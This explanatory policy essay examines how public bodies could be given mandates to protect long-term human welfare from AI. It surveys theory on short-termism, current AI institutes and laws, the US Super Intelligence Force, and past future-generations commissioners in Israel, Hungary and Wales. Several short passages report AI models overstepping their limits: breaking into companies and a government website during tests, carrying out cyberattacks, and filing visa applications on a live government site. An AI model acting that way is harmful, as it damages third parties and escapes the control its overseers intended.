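# Public bodies with a mandate to protect long-term human welfare from AI: design and accountability

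## What is a long-term welfare mandate, and why might AI call for one?

A long-term welfare mandate legally requires a public body to protect people's wellbeing over decades or generations, including that of people not yet born. The idea developed around problems such as climate change and public debt, where the costs of acting come now and the benefits come much later. Some writers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

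Suppose a company wants to start selling a new general-purpose AI model next month to schools, hospitals and government offices. Its tests have found no immediate danger, and sales would start producing revenue and tax this year. But some researchers suspect that children who rely on the model throughout school will reason less well at twenty-five, and that offices which hand their judgement over to it will, in fifty years, employ nobody who could take the work back. The evidence is thin, and a public body with a long-term welfare mandate would have to decide whether to delay the release for a year to look for better evidence or let it go ahead.

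What the regulator may do depends first on its *mandate*. A mandate consists of the purpose that a law or charter gives a public body and the duties and powers that come with it. The purpose matters as much as the powers. In June 2026 the US government used export-control powers to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled them for all users the same day (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). A government can therefore already take a commercial model offline within hours, but this one acted on national-security grounds, which would hardly have covered a slow loss of skill over fifty years.

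In *delegation*, elected politicians transfer a defined decision to a body that they do not direct day to day. The body then needs some *independence*, which means that people who dislike its decisions cannot instruct it, dismiss its members or defund it. In this case, those people are the company, its customers and perhaps a minister who has promised the jobs. *Accountability* means that the body must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

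*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to favor the interests of those it regulates over those of the public. It can begin without any bad intent, for example when officials rely on the company's engineers to explain the test results. Under a *dual mandate*, one body must both promote an activity and protect people from it. If the regulator in the example also has a target for how widely people use AI, a year's delay counts as a failure at half of its job.

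### Why elected governments undervalue later harms

Preferring the present can be reasonable. *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, a research survey by the political theorist Iñigo González-Ricoy, gives two reasons: later generations may be richer, and money that a government does not spend today can earn a return. Economists express the second reason as a discount rate. At 4 percent a year, a rate he cites from work on carbon taxes, a harm worth 100 in ten years counts as about 68 today, and the same harm in fifty years counts as about 14.

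González-Ricoy argues that short-termism is wrongful when it wastes resources or breaches a duty to later people. He cites an estimate that a dollar spent on preschool for disadvantaged African-American children yields about $12 in long-run social gains, after discounting at 5 percent a year. A government cannot justify passing up such a return by discounting future gains, so its short-termism must have another cause. He groups the possible causes as epistemic, motivational and institutional.

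Epistemic causes concern what people do not know or cannot easily picture. Voters may underestimate the chance of a climate disaster, or feel little for victims whom nobody can yet identify. Uncertainty may matter most. González-Ricoy reports a study by Shane Frederick in which people valued future lives less than present ones, largely because they doubted that the future people would exist or that the investment would reach them. When Frederick controlled for that doubt, the preference for present lives disappeared.

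The motivational causes are more familiar. Voters want benefits soon, and incumbents want to stay in office. González-Ricoy gives the example of Álvaro Nadal, a former director of Spain's budget office, who defended cuts to research by arguing that research does not pay in the short term.

Even informed and well-intentioned politicians may be unable to act, for institutional reasons. A country that cuts its emissions alone bears the cost, while others benefit without contributing. A programme that needs thirty years of funding depends on later politicians, who may drop it. (Economists study a closely related problem called *time inconsistency*, in which the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.) A government that delayed the AI model in the example would face similar problems, because the company could launch it abroad and the next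 government could lift the delay.

Still, short-termism varies among democracies. They differ widely in how much debt they run up, how much they spend on education and how well they protect their forests. González-Ricoy points out that a feature all democracies share cannot explain these differences. It is more useful to ask why some elected governments do better than others.

### Constraining politicians, or insulating decisions from them

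González-Ricoy focuses on two types of remedy. *Constraining devices* leave decisions with elected politicians but bind them to rules that carry consequences if broken. For example, a constitution may protect the environment for later generations, and courts may then strike down laws that violate that protection. According to *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, nearly half of all written constitutions address the wellbeing of future generations. Ordinary statutes can also bind politicians to some extent, for example by earmarking a tax for early education or placing revenue in a trust fund. Such statutes hold better when legislators break the goal into near-term targets, because journalists and voters can then see when one is missed.

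*Insulating devices* take decisions away from people who face election. Some are agencies with final authority in their field, such as independent central banks or a hypothetical energy agency that sets a carbon tax to meet an emissions target. Others are watchdogs, which mostly advise and monitor. Future-generations bodies are commissioners, ombudsmen and committees that speak for people who are not yet born or cannot yet vote. They have usually been watchdogs, and the Israeli and Hungarian ones did not last long in their original form.

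Rules provide certainty but adapt poorly to change. Legislators cannot foresee every contingency, and if they make rules easy to revise, they create loopholes. Tying a rule to something politicians cannot manipulate partly solves this problem. For example, a carbon price can be set to change with new findings in climate science. A body insulated from political pressure can revise its decisions as the evidence changes, which González-Ricoy considers a particular advantage when effects extend over very long periods.

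But independence does not make officials care about the future. Expertise has no bearing on a person's goals, and central bankers and judges seem no less partisan than anyone else. The public appears to share this doubt about independent officials. In survey experiments by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, constraining devices increased support for long-term investments, while insulating devices had no observable effect, apparently because citizens could not tell what the insulated officials would do. González-Ricoy concludes that constraining devices generally do better, though good design can fix some of insulation's faults.

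A long-term welfare mandate combines two approaches, with politicians handing a decision to an insulated body and binding that body to a purpose. A tight purpose and close monitoring give officials less room to pursue their own ends, but also reduce their flexibility and their protection from electoral pressure. A legislature has to decide how to balance control over officials against their flexibility and insulation.

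### What AI changes

The most obvious complication is the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Four years is about one electoral term. A statute with fixed technical thresholds could be out of date before its first review, which strengthens the argument for a body that can revise its own rules.

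The relevant expertise is also unusually concentrated in private companies. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, employ many of the people who understand those models and hold much of the evidence about them. In September 2026 Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies the previous May during a test of its cyber capabilities. The disclosure followed an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, but if a model is slowly changing how children learn, the best record may be in the developer's own usage logs.

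The gains from AI can also arrive before the losses. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that replacing workers with AI brings immediate, countable gains but later erodes an organisation's own capability. Firms often reward managers for the near-term savings. Politicians face a similar temptation, because AI can offer a way around a problem they would otherwise have to confront. This is the motivational cause again, but with a larger reward.

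Some of the harms might also be irreversible. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions focus on whatever is most salient, neglect their own capacity to deliberate, and delegate more to AI as that capacity shrinks. Eventually nobody can contest what the systems decide. The paper's proposed remedies include protected budgets for prevention and deliberately slow decisions. The argument is speculative, since it concerns institutions around 2049, and it depends mostly on the claim that the outcome is irreversible. Organisations have rebuilt lost skills before, though with difficulty. Even if only part of the argument holds, a mistake that weakens institutions' capacity to deliberate would be harder to correct than an ordinary one.

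All of this makes a long-term mandate more attractive. Two other features make one harder to carry out.

One is deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. The model in the example might weaken children's reasoning, or it might give millions of them their first good tutor. If Frederick is right that doubt drives much of the neglect of future people, then AI is a case where they are likely to be neglected, because the doubt is large and some of it is reasonable.

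The other is that harm from AI has no agreed measure, whereas a climate agency can count tonnes of carbon dioxide. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, John P. Nelson points out that people who all support fairness disagree fiercely over what is fair, and that what benefits one group often harms another. He proposes starting from "public values", goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses, and lists nine, including public safety, public health, democratic governance and widely shared prosperity. A survey of more than 2,000 US citizens by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman offers some evidence of such consensus. Over 90 percent supported physical safety and freedom of speech, and over 80 percent supported privacy and access to health care. A regulator could use such a list to decide which kinds of harm to look for, but it doesn't show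 how to weigh one value against another. The survey also covered only Americans living now, so it may not reflect what people elsewhere or in future generations value.

### Long-term welfare and the prevention of catastrophe

Proposals for AI regulators often have a narrower aim. Australia announced a new regulator in November 2026 after an OpenAI model broke into a government website (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, admit independent evaluators, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. "Serious risks" might cover slow harms, but the government has not yet published a draft bill. In the United States,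 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) calls for a commission with emergency powers against "imminent or catastrophic threats", and none of its sixteen preliminary notes concerns future generations.

Catastrophe prevention deals with events such as a crippling cyberattack, an engineered pathogen, or the loss of human control over an AI system. Such an event would happen at an identifiable time, nearly everyone agrees it would be bad, and people alive today would be among its victims. Elected politicians therefore have at least some selfish reason to prevent it.

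Slow harms lack all of these advantages. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) traces one possible source of them to the way developers train conversational systems. People rate answers or choose the better of two, and developers use those judgements to shape the model's output. The judgements reflect satisfaction in the moment and carry little information about the user's life five years on. The paper examines possible long-term harm to cognitive capacity, relationships, emotional wellbeing, agency and sense of identity. All of these could decline across a population without any single identifiable incident.

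Preventing extinction is part of protecting long-term welfare, since people who never live have no welfare to protect. But a mandate to prevent extinction would not cover everything that affects long-term welfare. The model in the opening example would pass a test for catastrophic risk, and only a wider mandate would require the regulator to ask about the children.

A wider mandate risks covering so much that it binds nobody. González-Ricoy's account of what present people owe to later ones suggests a limit. He favours a duty of equality toward children, who will share institutions with today's adults, and a duty of *sufficiency* toward people not yet born, which means leaving conditions in which nobody falls below some minimum standard of living. Because this standard rests on basic needs, which change little, a regulator need not guess what people in 2076 will prefer. On John Rawls's version,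 the duty is to leave what a just society needs to keep going. A government that no longer had anyone able to make its decisions would presumably fall short of that, even if its citizens were rich.

### The case against a new body

Many governments already have agencies that could deal with much of this. A medicines regulator can judge an AI system that diagnoses disease, and a road-safety agency can judge one that drives. These agencies know the settings where harm would occur, and they have legal powers and staff. Nelson traces the US Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to public dismay at snake-oil medicines, pollution and road deaths, and he would have regulators and judges apply the same public values to AI. He would also let US states experiment, as Colorado and Texas have. In 2025, Yusuf and colleagues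 placed Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom among the countries that relied on existing regulation. Australia has since changed course because of a security incident, not concern for future generations.

Courts offer another route. Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to take care without requiring officials to forecast the future. Courts in the Philippines, Chile and the Netherlands have enforced constitutional duties of fairness between generations. More often, González-Ricoy notes, courts have been reluctant to enforce environmental provisions and have left the trade-offs to legislatures. An ordinary damages claim also needs a claimant, an injury and a provable cause. A woman of thirty who reasons somewhat less well than she might have would struggle to prove either the injury or its cause, and a person not yet born cannot sue.

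So the case for existing institutions is strong where harm appears soon and in a recognisable sector, but weaker where it spreads thinly across sectors and decades. Nelson himself observes that societies used these tools on earlier technologies, from cars to plastics, only after severe damage had occurred.

Even where the gap is real, a new body takes money and public attention that other institutions could use. González-Ricoy warns that a fragile body may be worse than none, because it commits people to long-term investments that a later majority can abandon. Other reforms may serve the future as a by-product. He cites research that links government transparency, low corruption and proportional electoral rules to better long-term policy, and such reforms are easier to pass because present voters also gain from them.

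Delaying AI also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to bring large gains in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. He considers a halt to development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He has an obvious interest, since his company, Anthropic, listed its shares in November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company faces pressure to satisfy both Wall Street and its safety commitments. Yet in the same essay Amodei asks the industry to slow down and proposes that regulators be able to block releases and even internal training, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

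Delay makes future people poorer, and a rough calculation shows the scale. Suppose incomes grow by 2 percent a year and a delay sets the whole economy back a full year, which is surely an exaggeration for one model. People living fifty years from now would then be about 2 percent poorer than without the delay. Ten such delays would leave them about 18 percent poorer. A patient who needs a treatment this year may lose its whole benefit. The regulator in the example has to weigh these losses against a harm of unknown size and probability to children, who cannot repeat their schooling if the researchers turn out to be right.

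## What are today's AI bodies told to do?

No public body today has quite the same job as the regulator in the example. Governments have created many AI bodies since 2023, but their founding texts are mostly about security, national leadership and economic growth. The European Union's AI Office comes closest because it can force a model off the market and the law it enforces covers harm to society as a whole.

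### The institutes that test models

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers told it to concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the use of AI for crime, and to leave bias and freedom of speech aside. Its staff test new models when developers agree to share them. It has no statute of its own and cannot delay a model's release.

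In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center is the main federal contact for companies that want the government to test their models, and it helps write voluntary standards. Its security work resembles the British institute's, but the department also told it to resist foreign rules that unnecessarily burden American technology. If a European regulator delayed the model in the example, CAISI might have to take the company's side.

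A presidential order of June 2026 added another layer of testing. It asks developers to voluntarily give federal agencies access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to the news site SOFX. The National Security Agency then runs classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber and national-security risks warrant closer scrutiny. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), speaks of ensuring that the country "continues to dominate globally". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) questions whether an administration that has gutted its agencies and can be swayed by outside interests can oversee these risks.

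### Europe, Asia and the United Nations

Under Article 1, the EU's AI Act aims to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes enforcement as divided between the AI Office, the European Commission and authorities in the member states. For general-purpose models, the Commission holds the main powers and acts through the AI Office. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, fine the developer, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

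The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it defines broadly enough to include large-scale harm to public health or to society as a whole. That definition could cover the children in the example. But the voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must look for other systemic risks too, and the code leaves open whether a gradual loss of skill would count.

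Recital 27 of the Act cites earlier ethical guidelines that recommend monitoring AI's long-term impacts on individuals, society and democracy. But a recital explains a law's aims and creates no duty.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 leans toward promoting the use of AI. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister, and its aims are better lives for citizens and a sound economy. The government can issue guidance, request information and publish its findings, but Prabhakar and colleagues note that the Act has no penalties for companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists its aims as people's rights and dignity, their quality of life and national competitiveness. A committee under the president sets strategy, and the science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. Quality of life is close to a welfare purpose, but the clause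 listing these aims sets no period over which to judge it and no order of priority if it conflicts with competitiveness.

The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and report once a year without prescribing policy. The idea came from the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future, which has a Declaration on Future Generations annexed to it. The panel could therefore study harms that develop slowly within its mandate, but it has no power over any company or government.

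### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. It is to align the work of federal agencies so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and it "will protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The promise to protect and improve lives could support a welfare mandate, but it covers only Americans and doesn't mention later generations. Trump seems to give more weight to leading in AI. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that he has made clear that outpacing China and preserving the economic gains from AI matter more to him than growing public concern.

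Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. His three vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Hindustan Times reports that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The reported charter lists former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Trump's previous AI czar, David Sacks, as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None of the officials named in these reports runs a health, education or labor department. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

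The Force's main product will be a report to the president. According to the Hindustan Times, the report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation under the Force's charter. The Force is also to look at threats to energy, finance, transport, farming, emergency services and water, and to consider whether the law should oblige AI companies to report breaches. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* quotes a related duty to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". Including excessive regulation is reasonable, since even a regulator devoted entirely to welfare would want to know its consequences. The reported topics do not include schools or the long-run effects of relying on AI.

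Clayton argues that leadership and protection belong together because a country that is first can better deal with the dangers that adversaries create. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in remarks reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor made a similar case to CNBC, saying that the goal was to "continue to win" and to do so responsibly, and that an American slowdown would not stop rivals. This is a good argument when the danger comes from abroad, as with a foreign cyberweapon. But being first does little to protect American children whose reasoning suffers from an American product, since releasing that product sooner would only expose them sooner.

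The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

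Incident reporting has moved fastest. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The Force then put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to report such incidents (Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A day later three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. Clayton has said the public wants government to be "the cop on the beat", and the Force is considering mandatory reporting, but he also wants to avoid "holding people back" from developing the technology (MeriTalk (2026)).

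For now the Force can recommend measures but cannot itself give orders to companies, though some of its members have powers of their own. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and a later president could dissolve it without a vote. Her party won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party is eager to use its majorities to oversee AI companies, though its plans for legislation remain unclear.

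The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate prosecutions, recommend enforcement priorities that preserve public safety, and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It also absorbs a group the department set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court.

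### The White House accord

The Force also oversees the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), though friendly to the administration, points out that the accord contains no standards for an auditor to apply.

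On 3 December, members of the Force met the signatories and agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to hold the first board reviews by that date too. The minimum standards will be internal, so each company may set the standards that its own auditor checks.

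The companies also choose and pay the auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Kupor has said that the government will not simply wait for companies to report on themselves and that officials should be able to verify compliance, but the accord gives officials no new power to do so.

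### What the states have added

California requires AI companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two auditing laws that the state passed in September 2026. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for private "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A panel of experts has also recommended mandatory testing and an emergency shutdown power, which California has not adopted. The state can already sue AI companies, and in November its attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that the company's agents had carried out.

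New York's RAISE Act sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to assess large frontier developers and publish yearly reports. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act takes effect in January 2027, and the state can seek fines from companies that break it.

A narrower example is a 2025 Illinois law that forbids using AI to provide psychotherapy. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work, and the state's licensing department can fine violators. The legislature could protect people seeking treatment this way because the law covered one use of AI for which a licensing system already existed, whereas the model in the earlier example has thousands of uses.

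The table compares these bodies. "No" in the third column means that the body's stated purpose does not refer to the long term or to future generations.

| Body | Stated objective | Long term or future generations | Power to stop a model | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Understand serious security risks from AI | No | None | Government decision |
| US CAISI | Test models, support voluntary standards and US innovation | No | None | Commerce Department decision |
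| EU AI Office | Enforce a law that promotes uptake and protects health, safety and rights | Only in a recital | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, through the Commission | Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act |
| Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters | Promote AI for better lives and a sound economy | No | None | Statute |
| South Korea's AI committee and science ministry | Protect rights and dignity, improve quality of life, strengthen competitiveness | No | The ministry can order a company to stop a violation | Statute |
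| UN scientific panel | Assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | No | None | General Assembly resolution |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Keep the US in the lead, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives | No | None of its own | Presidential announcement and charter |
| California's verification and auditor schemes | Independent assessment of safety and legal compliance | No | None | Statute |
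| New York's AI office | Assess large frontier developers and report on them | No | None, though the state can seek fines | Statute, from January 2027 |

### Adoption and growth goals

Many of these bodies work under governments that also have an *adoption goal*, a target for how widely people use AI or for a country's share of the AI market. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions, and its stated objective, in the copy that Chiang posted online, is to achieve the president's vision of "global AI dominance". A White House (2025) executive order that December described "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and called for companies to be free of "cumbersome regulation", especially from the states. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration's March 2026 blueprint for Congress listed American AI dominance alongside the protection of children.

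These American goals set a direction but no numerical target. The EU's Digital Decade programme, adopted in 2022, aims for at least 75 percent of businesses to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. EU officials can measure progress toward that target every year, but they have no comparable figure for the long-term impacts mentioned in the recital.

In Britain, which relies on its existing regulators, the pressure on them is more direct. Since 2017 many of them have had a legal duty, under the Deregulation Act 2015, to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". They must consider growth but need not put it first. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended that every regulator also publish a yearly account of how it had enabled growth and innovation through AI. It suggested a central body with a higher tolerance for risk, which could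 override sector regulators in some cases. A regulator that delayed the model in the example would have to explain the delay in its yearly account. Outside Wales, it would have no equally general duty to explain how an early release might affect people in fifty years.

### The case for adoption goals

People who defend such goals can also appeal to human welfare. The Action Plan promises that winning the AI race "will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing" (quoted in the Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'*). The Alliance for the Future, a Washington advocacy group, argued in a 2024 manifesto that panic and reckless regulation would do more harm than good, and that decades of stagnation had already badly hurt Americans. The manifesto contains more assertion than evidence, but forgone benefits are real losses, for example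 to a patient who needs a treatment this year.

Regulators may also be biased toward delaying AI systems too long, because they want to avoid blame. A patient whom a faulty system misdiagnoses can sue, complain to a newspaper or appear before a legislature, but a patient whose tumor a delayed system would have caught probably never learns that the system existed. An adoption goal could correct this bias, since a duty to report on adoption gives officials a reason to consider patients harmed by delay as well.

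Goals for user numbers and market share do not measure whether people are better off. Prabhakar and colleagues list gains that governments hope for, such as less paperwork and better public services, but warn that deploying a model does not automatically produce any of them. The result depends on the quality of the data, how the system performs in its setting and the people around it. A count of users includes both pupils who have found a good tutor in AI and pupils who have stopped thinking for themselves. Market share is an even less direct measure of welfare, since a company can gain customers abroad without anyone at home being better off.

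Companies also promote adoption without help, because they earn money from it. That weakens the case for making adoption a public goal where the product sells well, as the model in the example presumably would. The case is stronger for uses that nobody profits from, such as a diagnostic tool for a rare disease or software that helps poor tenants with legal forms.

The Alliance for the Future would rather ban harmful acts than restrict a technology. Fraud committed with AI is still a crime, and the police can look for the person responsible. But no one commits an offence when a generation gradually loses a skill. To notice that loss, a school system would have to test pupils every year without AI. The same tests would show whether the AI tutor was working, so a government could base its goal on the results and leave targets for user numbers to the company.

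## What happened to the bodies created to speak for future generations?

Several democracies have already given a public body responsibility for later generations, which today's AI bodies lack. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as free and found 25 bodies that bring the interests of future generations into the work of a government or parliament. The first four date from 1993, and 16 of the 25 still existed when he published. Their job is to influence politicians, so none of them would have decided whether the AI model in the earlier example goes on sale. But their history shows how politicians treat an office meant to point out harms that will occur after the next election.

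### Israel's commissioner

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001 by amending the law that governs its work. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, took the post for a five-year term, with up to four staff and about €400,000 a year. In *Democratic Governance for the Future*, an atlas of such institutions published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Rose and Hoffmann (2026) place his mandate and Hungary's among the most ambitious of their kind.

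The law named twelve fields, including education, health and technology, and left out foreign and security policy. The Knesset sent Shoham every bill that was not confidential. If he thought a bill would clearly affect future generations, he notified the Speaker, and the committee handling the bill had to invite him to present a written evaluation. He could also propose bills and demand documents from ministries and state-owned companies.

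Accounts differ on whether Shoham had a veto. He had no formal power to reject a bill, but he could decide how long he needed to gather data and write his evaluation, and a delay could badly hurt a government with a budget to pass. Rose and Hoffmann say this was equivalent to a *suspensive veto*, which postpones a decision without preventing it. Shoham was careful with it because a simple majority of the Knesset could amend the law that created his office. He informally threatened to use it when he wanted faster passage of a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools.

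Shoham tried to leave future people as many choices as possible, without claiming to know what they would want, so he opposed decisions that would be hard to reverse. An AI regulator could apply the same test by asking whether offices that let a model make their judgements could resume making those judgements without it.

According to the atlas, Shoham's office launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded, including an air-pollution law and legislation on childhood obesity. Shoham wrote or co-wrote three of the seven sources the atlas lists for Israel, so this may be a generous account. The count also does not show how many of the laws would have passed without him.

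The Knesset never replaced Shoham, leaving the post empty contrary to its own law. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues date the office's dissolution to 2005 in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a report from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. Rose also lists 2005, but counts a body as existing only while somebody holds the office, and notes that Israel's lasted much longer on paper. The atlas dates Shoham's term to 2001–2006 and the formal abolition to 2010. So the work stopped in 2005 or 2006, but the office legally existed until 2010. The reasons given for abolition included money and a conflict between elected members and appointed experts over how strong the mandate should be.

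### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary's parliament created an Ombudsman for Future Generations at the end of 2007. The campaign group Védegylet had worked for this for years, and two earlier attempts had failed. The third passed almost unanimously after supporters agreed to narrow the mandate from justice between generations to the environment. Sándor Fülöp took office as ombudsman in May 2008, with a staff of 35, mostly lawyers, and a budget of just under €1 million a year.

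His powers went further than Shoham's. He could investigate complaints from the public, demand confidential information from businesses and the government, and enter a site where irreversible environmental damage was imminent. Recipients of his recommendations had 30 days to respond. He could also suspend an administrative regulation that harmed the environment, pending a review of its legality, and refer laws to the Constitutional Court. An AI regulator would need a similar power to obtain developers' usage logs.

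In its first 18 months the office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations. It blocked a change to a Budapest district's development plan that would have increased pollution, and it got a factory to meet noise requirements. Rose and Hoffmann judge that its powers and funding were sufficient, though ministries sometimes sent it draft laws late.

Fülöp's legal protection was also strong. Only a two-thirds vote of parliament could remove him, and his six-year term was longer than a parliament's. His mandate drew on a constitutional right to a healthy environment, which the Constitutional Court had read as a duty to preserve nature for future generations. But in 2010 Viktor Orbán's coalition won a two-thirds majority, enough to rewrite the constitution. Its reform of late 2011 placed the ombudsman under the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Fülöp, who had also clashed with a wealthy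 supporter of the government, resigned in September 2012.

The office survives as one of two deputies to that commissioner, and the new constitution mentions it. Its formal responsibilities have barely changed, but the deputy needs the commissioner's agreement to exercise them. Rose therefore treats the independent ombudsman as having ended in 2011 and the deputy as a new body. Someone who read only the constitution would conclude that Hungary still protects future generations about as well as it did in 2008.

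### Wales and its public bodies

Wales placed most of the responsibility on public bodies themselves. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 followed a national consultation called "The Wales We Want". The Act now covers 56 bodies, including the Welsh Government, local councils and health boards. Each must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven national goals, and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. The goals are a prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives.

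The Act also prescribes five "ways of working":

- **Long term:** balance present needs against the ability to meet later ones.
- **Prevention:** act before problems occur or get worse.
- **Integration:** consider how each objective affects the national goals and the objectives of other bodies.
- **Collaboration:** work with others who can help.
- **Involvement:** include the people concerned, in all their diversity.

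A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and monitors their progress. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker will hold it until 2030. The Welsh Government appoints the commissioner and controls the budget, which pays for 27 staff. In *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the Act by the Senedd (Welsh parliament) Equality and Social Justice Committee, one witness contrasted the office's £1.6 million a year with the almost £30 billion public sector it is supposed to guide, a ratio of about £1 to £19,000.

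The commissioner's strongest power is the review under section 20 of the Act. After examining how a body safeguards later generations, the commissioner can make recommendations. The body must publish a response and follow the recommendations unless it finds a good reason not to or chooses "an alternative course of action". This leaves a lot of room for refusal, but the body must explain any refusal publicly. Howe used the power twice. The committee found that accounting rules prevent the office from carrying over reserves to pay for such reviews, and it called this unacceptable because it exposes the commissioner to government interference.

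The Auditor General for Wales has a separate duty to examine whether public bodies apply the sustainable development principle when they set objectives and take steps toward them. The principle means meeting present needs without compromising the ability of later generations to meet theirs. He told the committee that in practice this duty largely confines him to examining how bodies set objectives, and he asked for a wider duty that would let him examine how they implement the Act overall.

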